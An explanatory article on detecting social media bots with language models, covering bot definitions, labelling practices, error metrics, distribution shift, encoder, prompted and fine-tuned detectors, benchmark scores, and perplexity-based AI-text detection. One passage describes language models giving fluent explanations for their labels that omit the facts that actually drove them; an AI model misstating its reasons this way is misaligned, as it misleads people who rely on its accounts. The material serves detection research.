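# Detecting social media bots with language models, and why detectors fail on new platforms and later data

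## What counts as a bot and how detectors are scored

A social bot is a social media account that relies on software for all or most of its posting or other activity. Some bots relay disaster warnings or post computer-generated art. Others inflate a politician's follower count, promote a stock or flood an argument with messages under invented names. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (Cresci, 2020) dates the first published methods for finding bots to January 2010. The usual tool is a bot detector, a classifier that takes evidence about an account (posts, profile, followers, timing) and returns either a label, bot or human, or a score that someone converts to a label by choosing a cut-off.

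Detectors now use language models to read an account's text, and bot operators use them to write it. Ferrara (2023) described both uses in *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT*, when ChatGPT was new. An LLM-driven bot is a social bot whose posts come from a large language model.

Platforms keep their own detection methods secret, so everyone else depends on detectors that academics build from public data. *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) cites studies in *Science*, *Nature* and *PNAS* that used such detectors to separate bots from people before analysing anything else. These detectors often score almost perfectly on the datasets they were trained on but far worse on accounts from another time or place, partly because of how "bot" is defined.

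### The definition and its hard cases

Cresci found that there was still no agreed definition after a decade of research. Computer scientists tended to define bots by technical traits such as activity level and degree of automation, and social scientists by their political effects. Newer definitions still differ. In *TRACE-Bot*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) require automation, imitation of humans and an aim to influence discussion. *Exploring social bots* (2024) defines a bot as an account "automated enough" to produce content or interact with others. The California Business and Professions Code (2024) counts an account as a bot when "all or substantially all" of its actions or posts are not the result of a person. The definition at the top, which considers only who or what runs the account, is closest to the Californian wording.

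A weather account that posts forecasts from a data feed and says so in its profile is a useful bot, but it would not count as a bot under the *TRACE-Bot* definition because it doesn't imitate anyone. The choice of definition considerably affects what ends up in a dataset. In *On Profiling Bots in Social Media*, Oentaryo, Murdopo and colleagues (2016) labelled active Twitter accounts from Singapore and found 589 bots, only 105 of which were spam bots. The rest spread news and job adverts or gathered content for their owners.

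A person who writes a week of posts on Sunday and has an application release them is a human user, because the person chose every word and decided that each post should go out, and the software only sent them. *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (Gorwa and Guilbeault, 2018) raises this case with TweetDeck, a popular scheduling tool, but does not settle it.

An account is still human-run if a person publishes its posts, even if a language model writes all of them. An AI-text detector, which judges whether a language model wrote a piece of text, could classify every post correctly without showing whether the account is automated. Reddit made the same distinction in March 2026. According to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026), the company labels permitted automated accounts but has no sitewide rule on AI-written text that people post themselves, which chief executive Steve Huffman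 called "part of how people will communicate in the future (albeit annoying)".

Accounts run by paid trolls are sometimes called bots, even though people operate them. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian company outside St Petersburg, allegedly housed hundreds of paid bloggers who posted pro-Russian content under fabricated profiles. Gorwa and Guilbeault note that journalists called them "Russian trolls" and "Russian bots" interchangeably. The two researchers would reserve "social bot" for automated accounts and use "sockpuppet" for a fake identity that a person operates by hand.

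Accounts run partly by a person and partly by software are hard to classify. They are usually called "cyborgs", a term Chu and colleagues defined in 2010 as a "bot-assisted human or human-assisted bot", and there is no agreed level of automation at which the first becomes the second. A broadcaster's account that tweets headlines automatically, with an editor checking it occasionally, is a bot because software does most of the running. A Reddit moderator who comments through a browser but uses a script for repetitive tasks is not a bot, though PPC Land reports that Reddit's system could still label the account as automated.

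The classification of accounts between those two depends on the counting rule. Oentaryo and colleagues used whichever pattern made up the majority of an account's posts. Ng and colleagues (2024) looked for accounts that switch between bot-like and human-like behaviour from one period to the next. Among 3.1 million Twitter users, they found that such accounts typically belonged to real activists and public figures who occasionally use automation. The same account can easily be human under the first rule and a cyborg under the second. Borderline cases are also becoming more common. *On Capturing the Narrative* (2026) describes campaigns in which AI drafts posts in bulk and human operators select, edit and publish them. People run those accounts if the operators choose each post, but software largely runs them if the operators approve every draft, and an outside observer would have trouble telling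 the difference.

### Four properties that travel under one name

People often use "bot" for an account with any of four properties: it is automated (software runs it), AI-written (AI generates its text), deceptive (it misleads its readers), or coordinated (it acts with other accounts under common direction). An account can have some of these properties without the others.

| Account | Automated | AI-written | Deceptive | Coordinated |
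|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared weather feed | Yes | No | No | No |
| Person who schedules posts | No | No | No | No |
| Person whose posts a language model writes | No | Yes | Depends | No |
| Paid troll on a troll farm | No | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes |
| Volunteer posting a campaign's AI-written messages | No | Yes | Yes, about who directs the message | Yes |
| LLM-driven bot posing as a voter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends |

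The volunteer in the fifth row comes from *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026), which calls the practice "cyborg propaganda". A campaign app sends real, verified people a caption that a language model has written in each person's own style, and they post it with a couple of taps. The audience correctly believes that the posters are human but mistakenly thinks they are speaking independently. A bot detector would be correct to clear every one of these accounts, so it would not stop the campaign.

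A bot label is a claim about the first column only. X's *About automated account labels* tells users that a labelled account is "not human-run", but doesn't address whether it is honest. A detector's score is a weaker claim than a label. *BotOrNot* (Davis, Varol and colleagues, 2016) describes its well-known Twitter tool as using more than a thousand features to measure how closely an account resembles the known characteristics of social bots. Resemblance is evidence of automation, but the strength of that evidence depends on which bots were known.

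Identity checks test something different again, which is whether a person is present at the time of the check. *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that X began asking suspect accounts for a selfie video, Face ID or Touch ID in October 2026. The volunteers in the fifth row would all pass, and so presumably would a bot if its owner completed the check.

### Where the labels come from

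Developers train a detector on accounts already labeled as bots or humans, then test it on other accounts from the same labeled set. Outsiders can almost never confirm whether a person or a program runs an account, so the labels are estimates too.

Most datasets rely on researchers or hired workers to label profiles by hand, but people are bad at this. Cresci cites an experiment in which hundreds of tech-savvy users recognised 91% of older bots but only 24% of newer ones. Annotators' instructions can also blur what counts as a bot. According to *Detection and impact estimation of social bots in the Chilean Twitter network*, annotators for TwiBot-20, a widely used Twitter dataset, looked for signs of automation but also for unoriginal tweets, near-duplicates and links to phishing or adverts, most of which could also come from a human spammer.

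Researchers who buy bots know where the accounts came from and don't have to guess which ones are bots. Sellers have offered fake followers for as little as $12 per thousand, but these are the cheapest bots on the market. They don't need to write or converse, and Cresci reports that a classifier using 19 readily available features detected them rather easily.

A honeypot is a decoy account that waits for bots to approach it. Lee and colleagues ran 60 honeypots on Twitter for seven months. According to Oentaryo and colleagues, Lee's team assumed that any user who followed or messaged two or more of them was a spam bot. This method collects accounts that approach strangers indiscriminately, so it misses bots that choose their targets and may include humans who contact many strangers.

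Some operators declare their bots. Mastodon, a decentralised social network, offers a box marked "This is an automated account", and Fedi.Tips' *Why are some accounts marked “Automated” on Mastodon?* describes ticking it as polite. Declared bots are reliable positive examples, but because their operators don't hide them, they are little help in training a detector to find undeclared bots.

The last source is platform takedowns, where researchers treat the accounts a platform has removed as bots. But platforms remove accounts for breaking rules, including rules on coordination, which human trolls can break too. The remaining accounts are also unreliable as examples of humans because they can include bots the platform missed. In one comparison that Cresci cites, platforms had removed 60% of older bots and 5% of newer ones.

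### The error measures, on 100 accounts

Suppose a sample holds 20 bots and 80 humans, and a detector calls 25 of the accounts bots.

| | Called bot | Called human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Humans | 10 | 70 | 80 |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, here 85 of 100, or 0.85. That is only 0.05 higher than the score from calling every account human, which would be 0.80.

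In this example, a detector flags 25 accounts in a sample of 20 bots and 80 humans, and 15 of the flagged accounts are bots. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are bots, 15/25 = 0.60. Recall is the share of bots that the detector flags, 15/20 = 0.75. The false positive rate is the share of humans that it wrongly flags, 10/80 = 0.125. Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse because both depend on the 10 wrongly flagged humans, but precision divides by the number of flagged accounts and the false positive rate divides by the number of humans in the sample. As a result, 40% of the flagged accounts are human even though the detector flags only 12.5% of the humans.

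F1 combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × (0.60 × 0.75) / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67

The F1 calculation leaves out the 70 correctly cleared humans, so adding a thousand more would not change the score. Macro-F1 partly corrects this by also computing F1 with humans as the class to find (0.90 here) and averaging the two scores, which gives 0.78. Balanced accuracy averages the share of bots caught and the share of humans cleared, which gives (0.75 + 0.875) / 2 = 0.81.

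AUC is calculated from a detector's scores instead of its labels. It is the share of bot-human pairs in which the bot has the higher score, with a tie counted as half. The table's 20 bots and 80 humans form 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs. A detector that ranks accounts at random gets about 0.5, and one that scores every bot above every human gets 1. If the detector in the table gave only two scores, 1 for accounts it labels as bots and 0 for accounts it labels as human, the bot would score higher in 15 × 70 = 1,050 pairs and tie in 500, for an AUC of (1,050 + 250)/1,600 = 0.81, the same as the balanced accuracy. Finer scores would break the ties, which could raise or lower the AUC. Since AUC depends only on the order of the scores, a detector can keep a high AUC on new data while its old cut-off flags far too many people.

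The choice of metric matters because many datasets are imbalanced. The midterm-2018 dataset, drawn from Twitter accounts that used hashtags about that year's US elections, holds 42,446 bots and 8,092 humans by the count of Hays and colleagues. A detector that calls every account a bot gets a recall of 1, a precision and accuracy of 0.84, and an F1 of 0.91, even though it mislabels all 8,092 humans. Its balanced accuracy and AUC are both 0.5, no better than chance. On the 100 accounts above, the same rule gets an F1 of 0.33, so a difference in F1 between two datasets may reflect only their proportions of bots and humans. Accuracy can also mislead when humans are the majority. The yang-2013 dataset has 10,000 humans and 1,000 bots, so calling every account human is 91% accurate.

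Hays and colleagues report balanced accuracy for this reason. They add that this measure becomes less useful once one knows the proportion of bots where the detector will run.

### Four changes that can break a detector

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a detector learned from and the data it is used on. If *x* is an account's features and *y* is its true class, bot or human, the detector has in effect estimated P(*y* | *x*), the probability that an account with those features is a bot. Four things can then go wrong.

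New data can contain kinds of account that were rare or absent in training, so P(*x*) changes while P(*y* | *x*) stays the same. For example, a detector trained on purchased fake followers has little information for classifying accounts that hold conversations. It should perform as well as before on familiar kinds of account, and the new errors should be concentrated among unfamiliar ones.

The share of bots, P(*y*), can change while the features of bots and humans, P(*x* | *y*), stay the same. Estimates that Cresci collected put bots at about 15% of active Twitter accounts in 2017, but at 71% of the users mentioning trending US stocks in a 2019 study. This kind of change affects a detector's precision but not its recall or false positive rate. A new cut-off may be enough to fix the detector, provided the new share is known.

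The meaning of the features can change, which changes P(*y* | *x*) itself; when this happens over time, it is called concept drift. Suppose bots post constantly and humans rarely in the training data, but the pattern is reversed in the new data. The detector will then be systematically wrong. Hays and colleagues suggest this may be why some detectors they trained on one dataset and tested on another had a balanced accuracy well below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. Fixing this requires new labels, because changing the cut-off is not enough.

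Missing features can also reduce accuracy, even if the accounts have not changed. To compare datasets on equal terms, Hays and colleagues had to limit their inputs to four counts (followers, accounts followed, tweets and list memberships), and two datasets lacked the fourth. In a separate test, they fitted very simple classifiers to each dataset and came within ten percentage points of the best published accuracy on all except rtbust-2019, where they fell 22 points short. The bots in that dataset had stood out by the timing of their retweets, but Hays and colleagues did not have the timing data.

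Real cases combine these changes. An LLM-driven bot that behaves like an ordinary user is a new kind of account, and once there are many of them, ordinary behavior becomes weaker evidence that an account belongs to a person. Moving a detector from X to Reddit can bring all four changes at once, and a drop in its score is not enough to tell which of them caused it.

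## How language models classify accounts

A language model takes text as input, but an account is a mixture of posts, counts, dates and links to other accounts. A detector's designer has to decide how to present this mixture to the model and how to get a classification from the model. Three designs are common: an encoder with a small classifier on top, a large model prompted to classify the account, and a large model fine-tuned on labelled accounts.

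An invented Twitter account, Tidewater Joe, will help to compare the ways language models classify accounts. Its profile reads "Retired ferry captain. Coffee, tides, common sense." It has 310 followers, follows 2,150 accounts, has posted 8,400 times in three years and has no verification badge. Its recent posts include complaints about fuel prices, praise for the morning light on the harbour and a link to an article about an election. The captain does not exist, and a program writes and sends every post.

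### An encoder with a classifier on top

The encoder splits each post into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Fuel prices up again" might give four tokens, and "Tidewater" might give two. The encoder then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the token and the words around it. The base version of RoBERTa, an encoder that many bot detectors use, produces 768 numbers per token.

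The classifier takes one vector per account, so the next step is to pool the token vectors. In *Improving Fake Profile Detection Through Multimodal Learning and Research-Guided Feature Integration*, Hirwa, Dahunsi and colleagues (2026) average the token vectors within each post, number by number, and then average the post vectors over a user's 200 most recent posts.

Averaging takes little computation, but it loses information. One giveaway post among 200 gets only a two-hundredth of the weight in the account's vector, and the average does not record whether Joe's posts varied or repeated each other. *BotCF*, a 2025 detector by Liu, Li and colleagues, partly makes up for this by adding a feature that measures how far each of an account's tweets lies from the account's average.

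*BotRGCN* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2021) combines text with account metadata by joining four vectors end to end. The first two represent the profile description and the tweets. The third holds six counts, such as followers and days active, and the fourth holds eleven profile settings, such as whether the account still has the default picture. Each count is rescaled to show how far it lies from the average, because otherwise a large count, such as 8,400 posts, would outweigh a small one, such as the length of a screen name.

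Call the joined vector *x*. The simplest classifier multiplies each number in *x* by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into a probability:

ŷ = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*x* + *b*))

Here *w* holds the weights, *b* is a constant and ŷ is the estimated probability that the account is a bot. Many detectors use a small neural network for this step, but its output is still this probability.

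Training chooses the weights that minimise cross-entropy, a penalty for giving the correct label a low probability. With *y* = 1 for a bot and *y* = 0 for a human, the loss over all labelled accounts is

L = −Σ [*y* log ŷ + (1 − *y*) log(1 − ŷ)]

Only one of the two terms is nonzero for any given account. If the classifier gives Joe a score of 0.7 and the label is "bot", Joe adds −log 0.7 = 0.36 to the loss. If an annotator had mislabelled Joe as human, the same score would add 1.20, and a more confident score of 0.99 would add 4.61. Training would then adjust the weights towards classifying accounts like Joe as human, reproducing the annotator's mistake. BotRGCN's loss also includes the term λΣ*w*², which penalises large weights and so helps keep the detector from relying too heavily on any one feature.

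Hirwa and colleagues froze the encoder and trained only the classifier. *LMBot* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) trained both. It also dropped the joining step by putting the username, location, follower count and other metadata in the same text as the profile and posts, so the encoder processes Joe's account as one long passage. RoBERTa fine-tuned this way reached an accuracy of 0.841 on TwiBot-20. The best earlier graph-based detector in the comparison, which also used data on who follows whom, reached 0.847.

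### Asking a large model for a verdict

A prompt describes the task, presents the account as text and ends where the answer should go. *What Does the Bot Say?* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2024) uses a metadata prompt that would present Joe's account as a short list: follower count 310, following count 2150, tweet count 8400, verified false, active years 3, followed by "Label:". The model continues the text, ideally with "bot" or "human". A few-shot prompt puts similar lists with their correct labels before Joe's, and the model can pick up a pattern from them without any change to its weights. A zero-shot prompt leaves out these examples.

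Giving a model examples doesn't always help. Feng and colleagues found that performance rose steadily as the number of examples increased from 0 to 16. But in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, La Gatta et al. (2026) found that four examples lowered the accuracy of a small Llama 3.1 model on TwiBot-20 from 0.51 to 0.46.

The wording of the prompt matters too. *MAG-Bot* (Zhao and Qi, 2026) tested four versions of a zero-shot prompt on the same 20 accounts. The first version clearly failed, detecting no bots and reaching an accuracy of only 0.35. The next three scored 0.60, 0.45 and 0.55, but their order is uncertain because, with only 20 accounts, each verdict changes accuracy by five percentage points.

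Some prompted models also fail to return a usable label, whereas an encoder's classifier always returns a number. In *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection*, Veit and Lones (2025) got no usable label from Mistral-7B for 45% of accounts. Other models failed less often, and Qwen2.5-7B failed on about 2% of accounts when the prompt contained only metadata.

Zhao and Qi's system, MAG-Bot, classifies an account using four prompts. Three of them produce separate reports on the account's activity, its writing style, and whether its biography and topics fit together. The fourth prompt contains only these reports, without the account itself, and produces the verdict.

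### Fine-tuning a large model

Fine-tuning a large model starts from the same kind of prompt. Each labelled account becomes a training example containing an instruction, the account's details and the correct answer. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the correct answer more probable, using the same cross-entropy penalty as before. The model retains its general knowledge of language, but its weights now also encode which accounts had which labels in the training data.

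Adjusting billions of weights takes a lot of computing resources. A common shortcut is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes each large matrix of weights *W* and adds to it the product *BA* of two much thinner matrices. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million weights. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, training sets only 65,536 weights.

Qiao, Tang and colleagues combine this with ideas from the encoder design in *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning* (2026). They write Joe's profile into a fixed series of text slots, using a placeholder such as "unavailable" where a dataset lacks a field. A separate language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, condenses his posts into categories for theme, sentiment, emotional tone, style and purpose. A LoRA-tuned model turns the full description into a vector, and a classifier uses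 the vector to label the account as bot or human.

The fixed format lets one detector train on datasets that record different things. This matters because Qiao and colleagues built their detector to work on datasets it had not seen. But the format also removes much of the detail before the tuned model receives any input. If Joe used the same stock phrase every morning, the detector could use that fact only if one of the categories captured it.

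### Adding follower links

Bots often work in groups, so the accounts around Joe may give away more than Joe's own profile does. Graph methods treat each account as a point and each follow as a line between two points, and let information pass along the lines. BotRGCN starts from the joined vector for each account and updates it as follows:

*x*ᵢ′ = Θ_self *x*ᵢ + Σᵣ (1/|*N*ᵣ(*i*)|) Σⱼ Θᵣ *x*ⱼ

Here *i* is Joe, *r* is the type of link (accounts that follow Joe, or accounts that Joe follows), *N*ᵣ(*i*) is the set of accounts with that link to Joe, and *j* is each account in that set. The Θs are matrices learned in training. Joe's new vector is a transformed version of the old one, plus a transformed average of Joe's followers' vectors and another of the vectors of accounts Joe follows. A second round adds information from the neighbours' neighbours. BotRGCN uses two rounds and reached an accuracy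 of 0.846 on TwiBot-20.

The drawback of graph networks is the amount of data they need. Cai and colleagues estimated that checking 20 new accounts with a two-round graph network would mean fetching 552 more accounts, which could take about 400 seconds through Twitter's data interface. Their text-only detector, LMBot, classified the same 20 in about 60 milliseconds once it had their text. Platforms can also close the interface. Feng and colleagues noted in 2024 that X had ended its data access programme for academic researchers.

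LMBot uses the graph during training only. Cai and colleagues first fine-tune the text model on labelled accounts. They then train a graph network that takes the text model's vectors as its starting point, and that network produces a "soft label" for each account, such as an 80% probability that Joe is a bot. Next they train the text model again, this time to match both the true labels and the soft ones:

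Loss = (1 − α) × (cross-entropy with the true labels) + α × (divergence from the soft labels)

The constant α sets the balance between the two terms, and the full formula also penalises large weights. The improved text model then gives the graph network better vectors, and the cycle repeats until neither model improves on held-out accounts. Training one model to imitate another in this way is called distillation.

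LMBot's training raised accuracy on TwiBot-20 from 0.841 to 0.856, and the trained text model agreed with the graph network on 95.8% of accounts. But LMBot still classifies an account without data on who follows it. It has learned which profiles and posts tend to go with suspicious neighbours, so two accounts with identical text and metadata would get the same score even if only one of them was in the middle of a bot network.

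### Prompting against fine-tuning in 2024

Feng and colleagues tested prompting and fine-tuning on the same accounts. They used three models that newer ones have since overtaken: Mistral-7B, LLaMA2-70B and ChatGPT, in a version called GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. For each model they built five predictors:

- The metadata predictor used the five facts in Joe's list above.
- The text predictor found labelled posts similar to the account's own, put them in the prompt as examples, classified each of the account's posts and took a majority vote.
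- A third predictor used metadata and text together.
- Two further predictors added up to five of the accounts that follow the user or that the user follows, one in random order and the other with the most similar accounts first.

A majority vote of the five decided each account's classification. The prompted versions used 16 labelled examples by default, while the tuned versions were trained on 1,000 labelled accounts. Feng and colleagues tested on 1,183 accounts from TwiBot-20 and 340 from TwiBot-22, a successor dataset with a million accounts.

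| Evidence | ChatGPT tuned, TwiBot-20 | ChatGPT tuned, TwiBot-22 | Mistral-7B prompted, TwiBot-20 | Mistral-7B tuned, TwiBot-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.812 | 0.724 | 0.551 | 0.688 |
| Text | 0.767 | 0.727 | 0.491 | 0.692 |
| Metadata and text | 0.862 | 0.721 | 0.516 | 0.610 |
| With follow links, random order | 0.890 | 0.718 | 0.570 | 0.821 |
| With follow links, most similar first | 0.883 | 0.727 | 0.583 | 0.793 |
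| Majority vote of the five | 0.899 | 0.769 | 0.609 | 0.804 |

Tuning raised Mistral-7B's accuracy with every kind of evidence, by as much as 25 percentage points when the evidence included follow links. Before tuning, Mistral was little or no better than a rule that called every account a bot. About 54% of the TwiBot-20 test accounts were bots, judging by the precision and recall that Feng and colleagues report. The rule would therefore have been more accurate than two of the five prompted predictors and within five points of the other three.

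Combining predictors by vote can lower the score when most of them are poor. LLaMA2-70B scored 0.727 on TwiBot-20 when prompted with metadata alone, but 0.661 when its five predictors voted. Voting did help with tuned ChatGPT, though on TwiBot-20 it classified only about 11 more of the 1,183 accounts correctly than the best single predictor did.

Feng and colleagues report that the tuned ChatGPT ensemble beat the strongest earlier detectors by 2.6% on TwiBot-20 and 9.1% on TwiBot-22, measured as relative gains in F1. Its accuracy on TwiBot-20 was 0.899, compared with 0.876 for BIC, a detector that combines text with follow links. On TwiBot-22 its accuracy was 0.769, compared with 0.731 for BotPercent, which combines many detectors. The TwiBot-22 difference is about 13 accounts, in a sample small enough that chance alone could move a score by four or five percentage points either way.

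The follow-link results come with another complication. The prompts printed in the paper attach a bot or human label to the neighbouring accounts. Only 11,826 of the roughly 229,580 accounts in TwiBot-20 have labels at all, so it is unclear how often this information was there to use. Someone checking an unfamiliar account would rarely have it, so 0.890 may be too optimistic for that purpose. (The paper also includes an experiment on disguising bots with language models, which is a separate matter.)

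### How much the text contributes

ChatGPT had an accuracy of 0.566 on TwiBot-20 when Feng and colleagues prompted it with text alone, barely better than labeling every account a bot. Its accuracy was 0.766 when they prompted it with five pieces of metadata. Tuning it on 1,000 accounts raised the text-only accuracy to 0.767, which means it classified nearly 240 more accounts correctly.

So the text did contain information about the labels, but ChatGPT could not use much of it without training. A profile of a retired ferry captain who likes coffee has no obvious signs of automation, so a model that hasn't been trained on the dataset has little basis for classifying it as a bot. A tuned model might have learned that profiles made of short lists of hobbies belonged to bots unusually often in TwiBot-20. That pattern could be a real sign of automation or a quirk of how the dataset's makers chose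 and labelled accounts, and the increase from 0.566 to 0.767 doesn't show which.

It is also uncertain how much of this text came from posts. Feng and colleagues describe a predictor that classifies an account's posts one by one, but the text prompt in their appendix contains only profile descriptions. If they used that prompt, the "text" scores measure how well the model can identify bots from short profile descriptions alone.

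Adding text to metadata raised tuned ChatGPT's accuracy on TwiBot-20 from 0.812 to 0.862. On TwiBot-22, the predictors that used metadata alone, text alone, or both differed by at most two correct classifications out of 340 accounts.

In most other experiments, metadata matters more than text. Cai and colleagues found that LMBot's accuracy on TwiBot-20 fell by 2.8 points when they removed tweets from its input and by 14.3 points when they removed metadata. In their BotCF experiments, Liu, Li and colleagues added one kind of evidence at a time to the follow links and found that profile properties helped more than text. When Veit and Lones gave three encoders each user's three latest tweets in addition to metadata, accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly. Hirwa and colleagues, working with 30,000 TwiBot-22 accounts, found that metadata alone was highly predictive and that most of the small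 gains from adding text and profile pictures were not statistically significant.

These experiments somewhat understate how much text helps. When one source of evidence is removed, the detector may recover some of the same information from the others, and LMBot without tweets still had Joe's profile description. The TwiBot-22 results may also favour metadata because, as Veit and Lones explain, the dataset's labels came partly from older classifiers that relied on account features. Even so, much of these detectors' accuracy comes from facts such as how many followers an account has, so they don't catch bots mainly by how they write.

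### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Recent graph-based detectors have improved slowly on TwiBot-20. BotCF reached an accuracy of 0.865 in 2025. *Boosting Bot Detection via Heterophily-Aware Representation Learning and Prototype-Guided Cluster Discovery* (2025) introduced BotHP, which reached 0.877, about three points above BotRGCN's 2021 score. Both scored below the tuned ChatGPT ensemble's 0.899, but the comparison is loose because the detectors had access to different information. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) reported in *HW-GNN* that another graph network improved F1 by an average of 4.3% over earlier methods across five benchmarks.

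TwiBot-22 has proved much harder than the older benchmark. *TwiBot-22* (2022), which introduced the dataset, reported an F1 of 0.873 for BotRGCN on the older benchmark and 0.575 on TwiBot-22. Three years later, BotCF reached 0.583. Its accuracy was higher, at 0.813, but its precision and F1 imply that about 28% of the test accounts were bots and that it caught slightly under half of them. Labeling every account human would have given an accuracy of about 0.72. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) lists BotBR, another graph-based system from 2025, as reporting the best results on TwiBot-22.

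Feng and colleagues' F1 of 0.792 on TwiBot-22 is not comparable with the other scores in the ranking, because their 340 test accounts were half bots and half humans, and F1 rises with the share of bots.

Trained encoders have also continued to outperform prompted models. Veit and Lones compared the two on samples of TwiBot-22 users. Their best encoder, RoBERTa, scored 0.774 with metadata and tweets. The best prompted model, Qwen2.5-14B, scored 0.558 without help and 0.655 when given four labelled examples and advice about which features to look for. Adding tweets to the metadata made all three smaller prompted models less accurate. Qwen2.5-7B fell by about 16 points, partly because it more often failed to answer.

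La Gatta et al. got a similar result on TwiBot-20, where their best prompted detector scored 0.669, against 0.746 for a conventional trained detector. When given no examples, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 caught only 23% of the bots, although 83% of the accounts it flagged were bots.

Zhao and Qi compared three detectors on 585 TwiBot-22 accounts, 421 of which were bots. A single zero-shot prompt had an accuracy of 0.585, MAG-Bot's team of prompts 0.702, and XGBoost, a conventional classifier built from decision trees, 0.733. Calling every account a bot would have scored 0.720, better than MAG-Bot. XGBoost came close to doing this, since its precision and recall imply that it cleared only 23 of the 164 humans. By balanced accuracy, XGBoost comes last at 0.55, behind the single prompt at 0.57 and MAG-Bot at about 0.60. All three scores are poor, and the sample gives little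 support for ranking the trained classifier first.

Prompted models might do better than these figures suggest if a stronger model were given the same prompt, since Veit and Lones, and La Gatta et al., used fairly small open models from 2024 or earlier. But a stronger model would still have the problem ChatGPT had with text alone, because an account's profile may contain nothing suspicious to someone who hasn't seen how accounts in the dataset are labeled.

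### Labels, running cost and stated reasons

Prompting needs the fewest labelled accounts, from 0 to 16 in these experiments, but researchers still need labels to check whether a prompt works. Zhao and Qi used them to discover that their first prompt caught no bots. Feng and colleagues tuned their models on 1,000 accounts, whereas by their count earlier detectors had trained on about 8,000 for TwiBot-20 and 700,000 for TwiBot-22. They argue that needing fewer labels justifies the extra computing, since labels are scarce and unreliable.

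Retraining the earlier detectors on the same 1,000 accounts would have made the argument stronger, because encoders may need far fewer labels than they usually get. Veit and Lones trained theirs on a few thousand accounts at most, and Cai and colleagues found that LMBot's performance stayed relatively stable when they cut its training labels to as little as a tenth.

Encoders need far less time and computation than large language models. LMBot took 60 milliseconds to process 20 accounts, or 3 milliseconds each, so a million accounts would take 50 minutes. Zhao and Qi's single prompt took 3.84 seconds and about 2,200 tokens per account, and MAG-Bot took 7.98 seconds and about 5,900 tokens. Processing a million accounts one after another would take 44 days with the single prompt and 92 days with MAG-Bot. Running many copies at once would shorten the time but not reduce the total computation.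 These comparisons are rough because the hardware differed. Fine-tuning a large model doesn't remove the extra computation. Feng and colleagues' ensemble needs at least five classifications from a large model for each account, and Qiao and colleagues' design needs one large model to summarise the posts before another can process the summary.

Large models can also generate explanations for their labels, which a plain encoder cannot do. This is the main advantage of prompting for someone who has to justify a decision about an account, but the explanation may not be the real reason for the label. Feng and colleagues prompt the model to give the label first and the explanation afterwards. A language model produces its output in order, so the explanation cannot have influenced the label.

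Asking a model for its reasons before its answer would not show whether those reasons determined the answer either. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) tested explanations on questions designed to reveal social bias, comparing how much each fact in a question affected a model's answer with how much the model's explanation implied it had. The explanations consistently left out facts about people's identity, whether or not those facts had affected the answer. The study did not test bot detection, but social media profiles are full of names, languages and places, so a model could classify an account based on one of these and then cite its follower count as the reason.

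An explanation can also sound fluent and sincere but be wrong. In one of Zhao and Qi's examples, a model given a single prompt judged an account to be human with 88% confidence because the account presented a coherent academic identity and had a natural, friendly tone. The dataset labeled the account a bot. MAG-Bot also classified it as a bot, with 58% confidence, because it had very little activity and a professional persona does not prove that a person runs an account. That reasoning also causes errors. Zhao and Qi report that MAG-Bot wrongly flagged more of the accounts that people run for institutions, and more of those belonging to real people with a narrow range of interests.

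MAG-Bot's records are somewhat more informative than a single explanation because the final prompt receives only the three reports, so whatever decided the verdict at that stage must have been in them. Each report could still misstate what produced its own conclusion. An analyst can check any of the three designs more directly, including the encoder that gives no reasons, by changing Joe's follower count or deleting the election link, then running the detector again to see whether the score changes.

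## Detecting AI-written posts and the accounts behind them

When a person posts text that ChatGPT wrote, an AI-text detector should flag the post, but a bot detector should not flag the account. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter for "as an ai language model", a phrase that ChatGPT often used when refusing a request. They checked 100 of the accounts that had posted it and judged that 76 probably belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's output.

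In the opposite case, a program reposts newspaper headlines all day. The account is a bot, but journalists wrote its posts, so an AI-text detector should not flag them. AI-text detection can therefore only help with LLM-driven bots, and even then it doesn't show that software runs the account. The experiments below mostly don't check this and treat an account that posts AI-written text as a bot.

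### Using word probabilities

Some AI-text detectors learn from labelled examples, as the account classifiers in the previous section do. Training-free, or zero-shot, detectors need no labelled examples. They run a text through an existing language model, which assigns a probability to every possible next token, and check how probable the actual tokens were. Language models tend to produce words to which other language models also assign a high probability, and people do so less consistently.

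The simplest measure is log-perplexity, the average improbability of a text's *L* tokens:

log PPL = −(1/*L*) Σᵢ log *q*(*x*ᵢ)

Here *q*(*x*ᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to token *i* after reading the tokens before it. Low perplexity suggests AI-written text, but perplexity also depends on the subject. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a GPT-4 passage about a capybara who is an astrophysicist. The words are a natural response to the prompt, but a detector doesn't have the prompt, and without it a capybara astrophysicist is so improbable that the passage had a higher perplexity than the average human text.

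Their detector, Binoculars, corrects for this with a second, closely related model *p*:

*B* = Σᵢ log *q*(*x*ᵢ) / Σᵢ Σᵥ *p*(*v*) log *q*(*v*)

The numerator measures how improbable the words in the text are, and the denominator does the same for the words *v* that the second model would probably have chosen at the same points. An odd subject raises both, so the ratio changes much less than the numerator alone. The capybara passage scored 0.73, well below the cut-off of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly classified it as AI-written.

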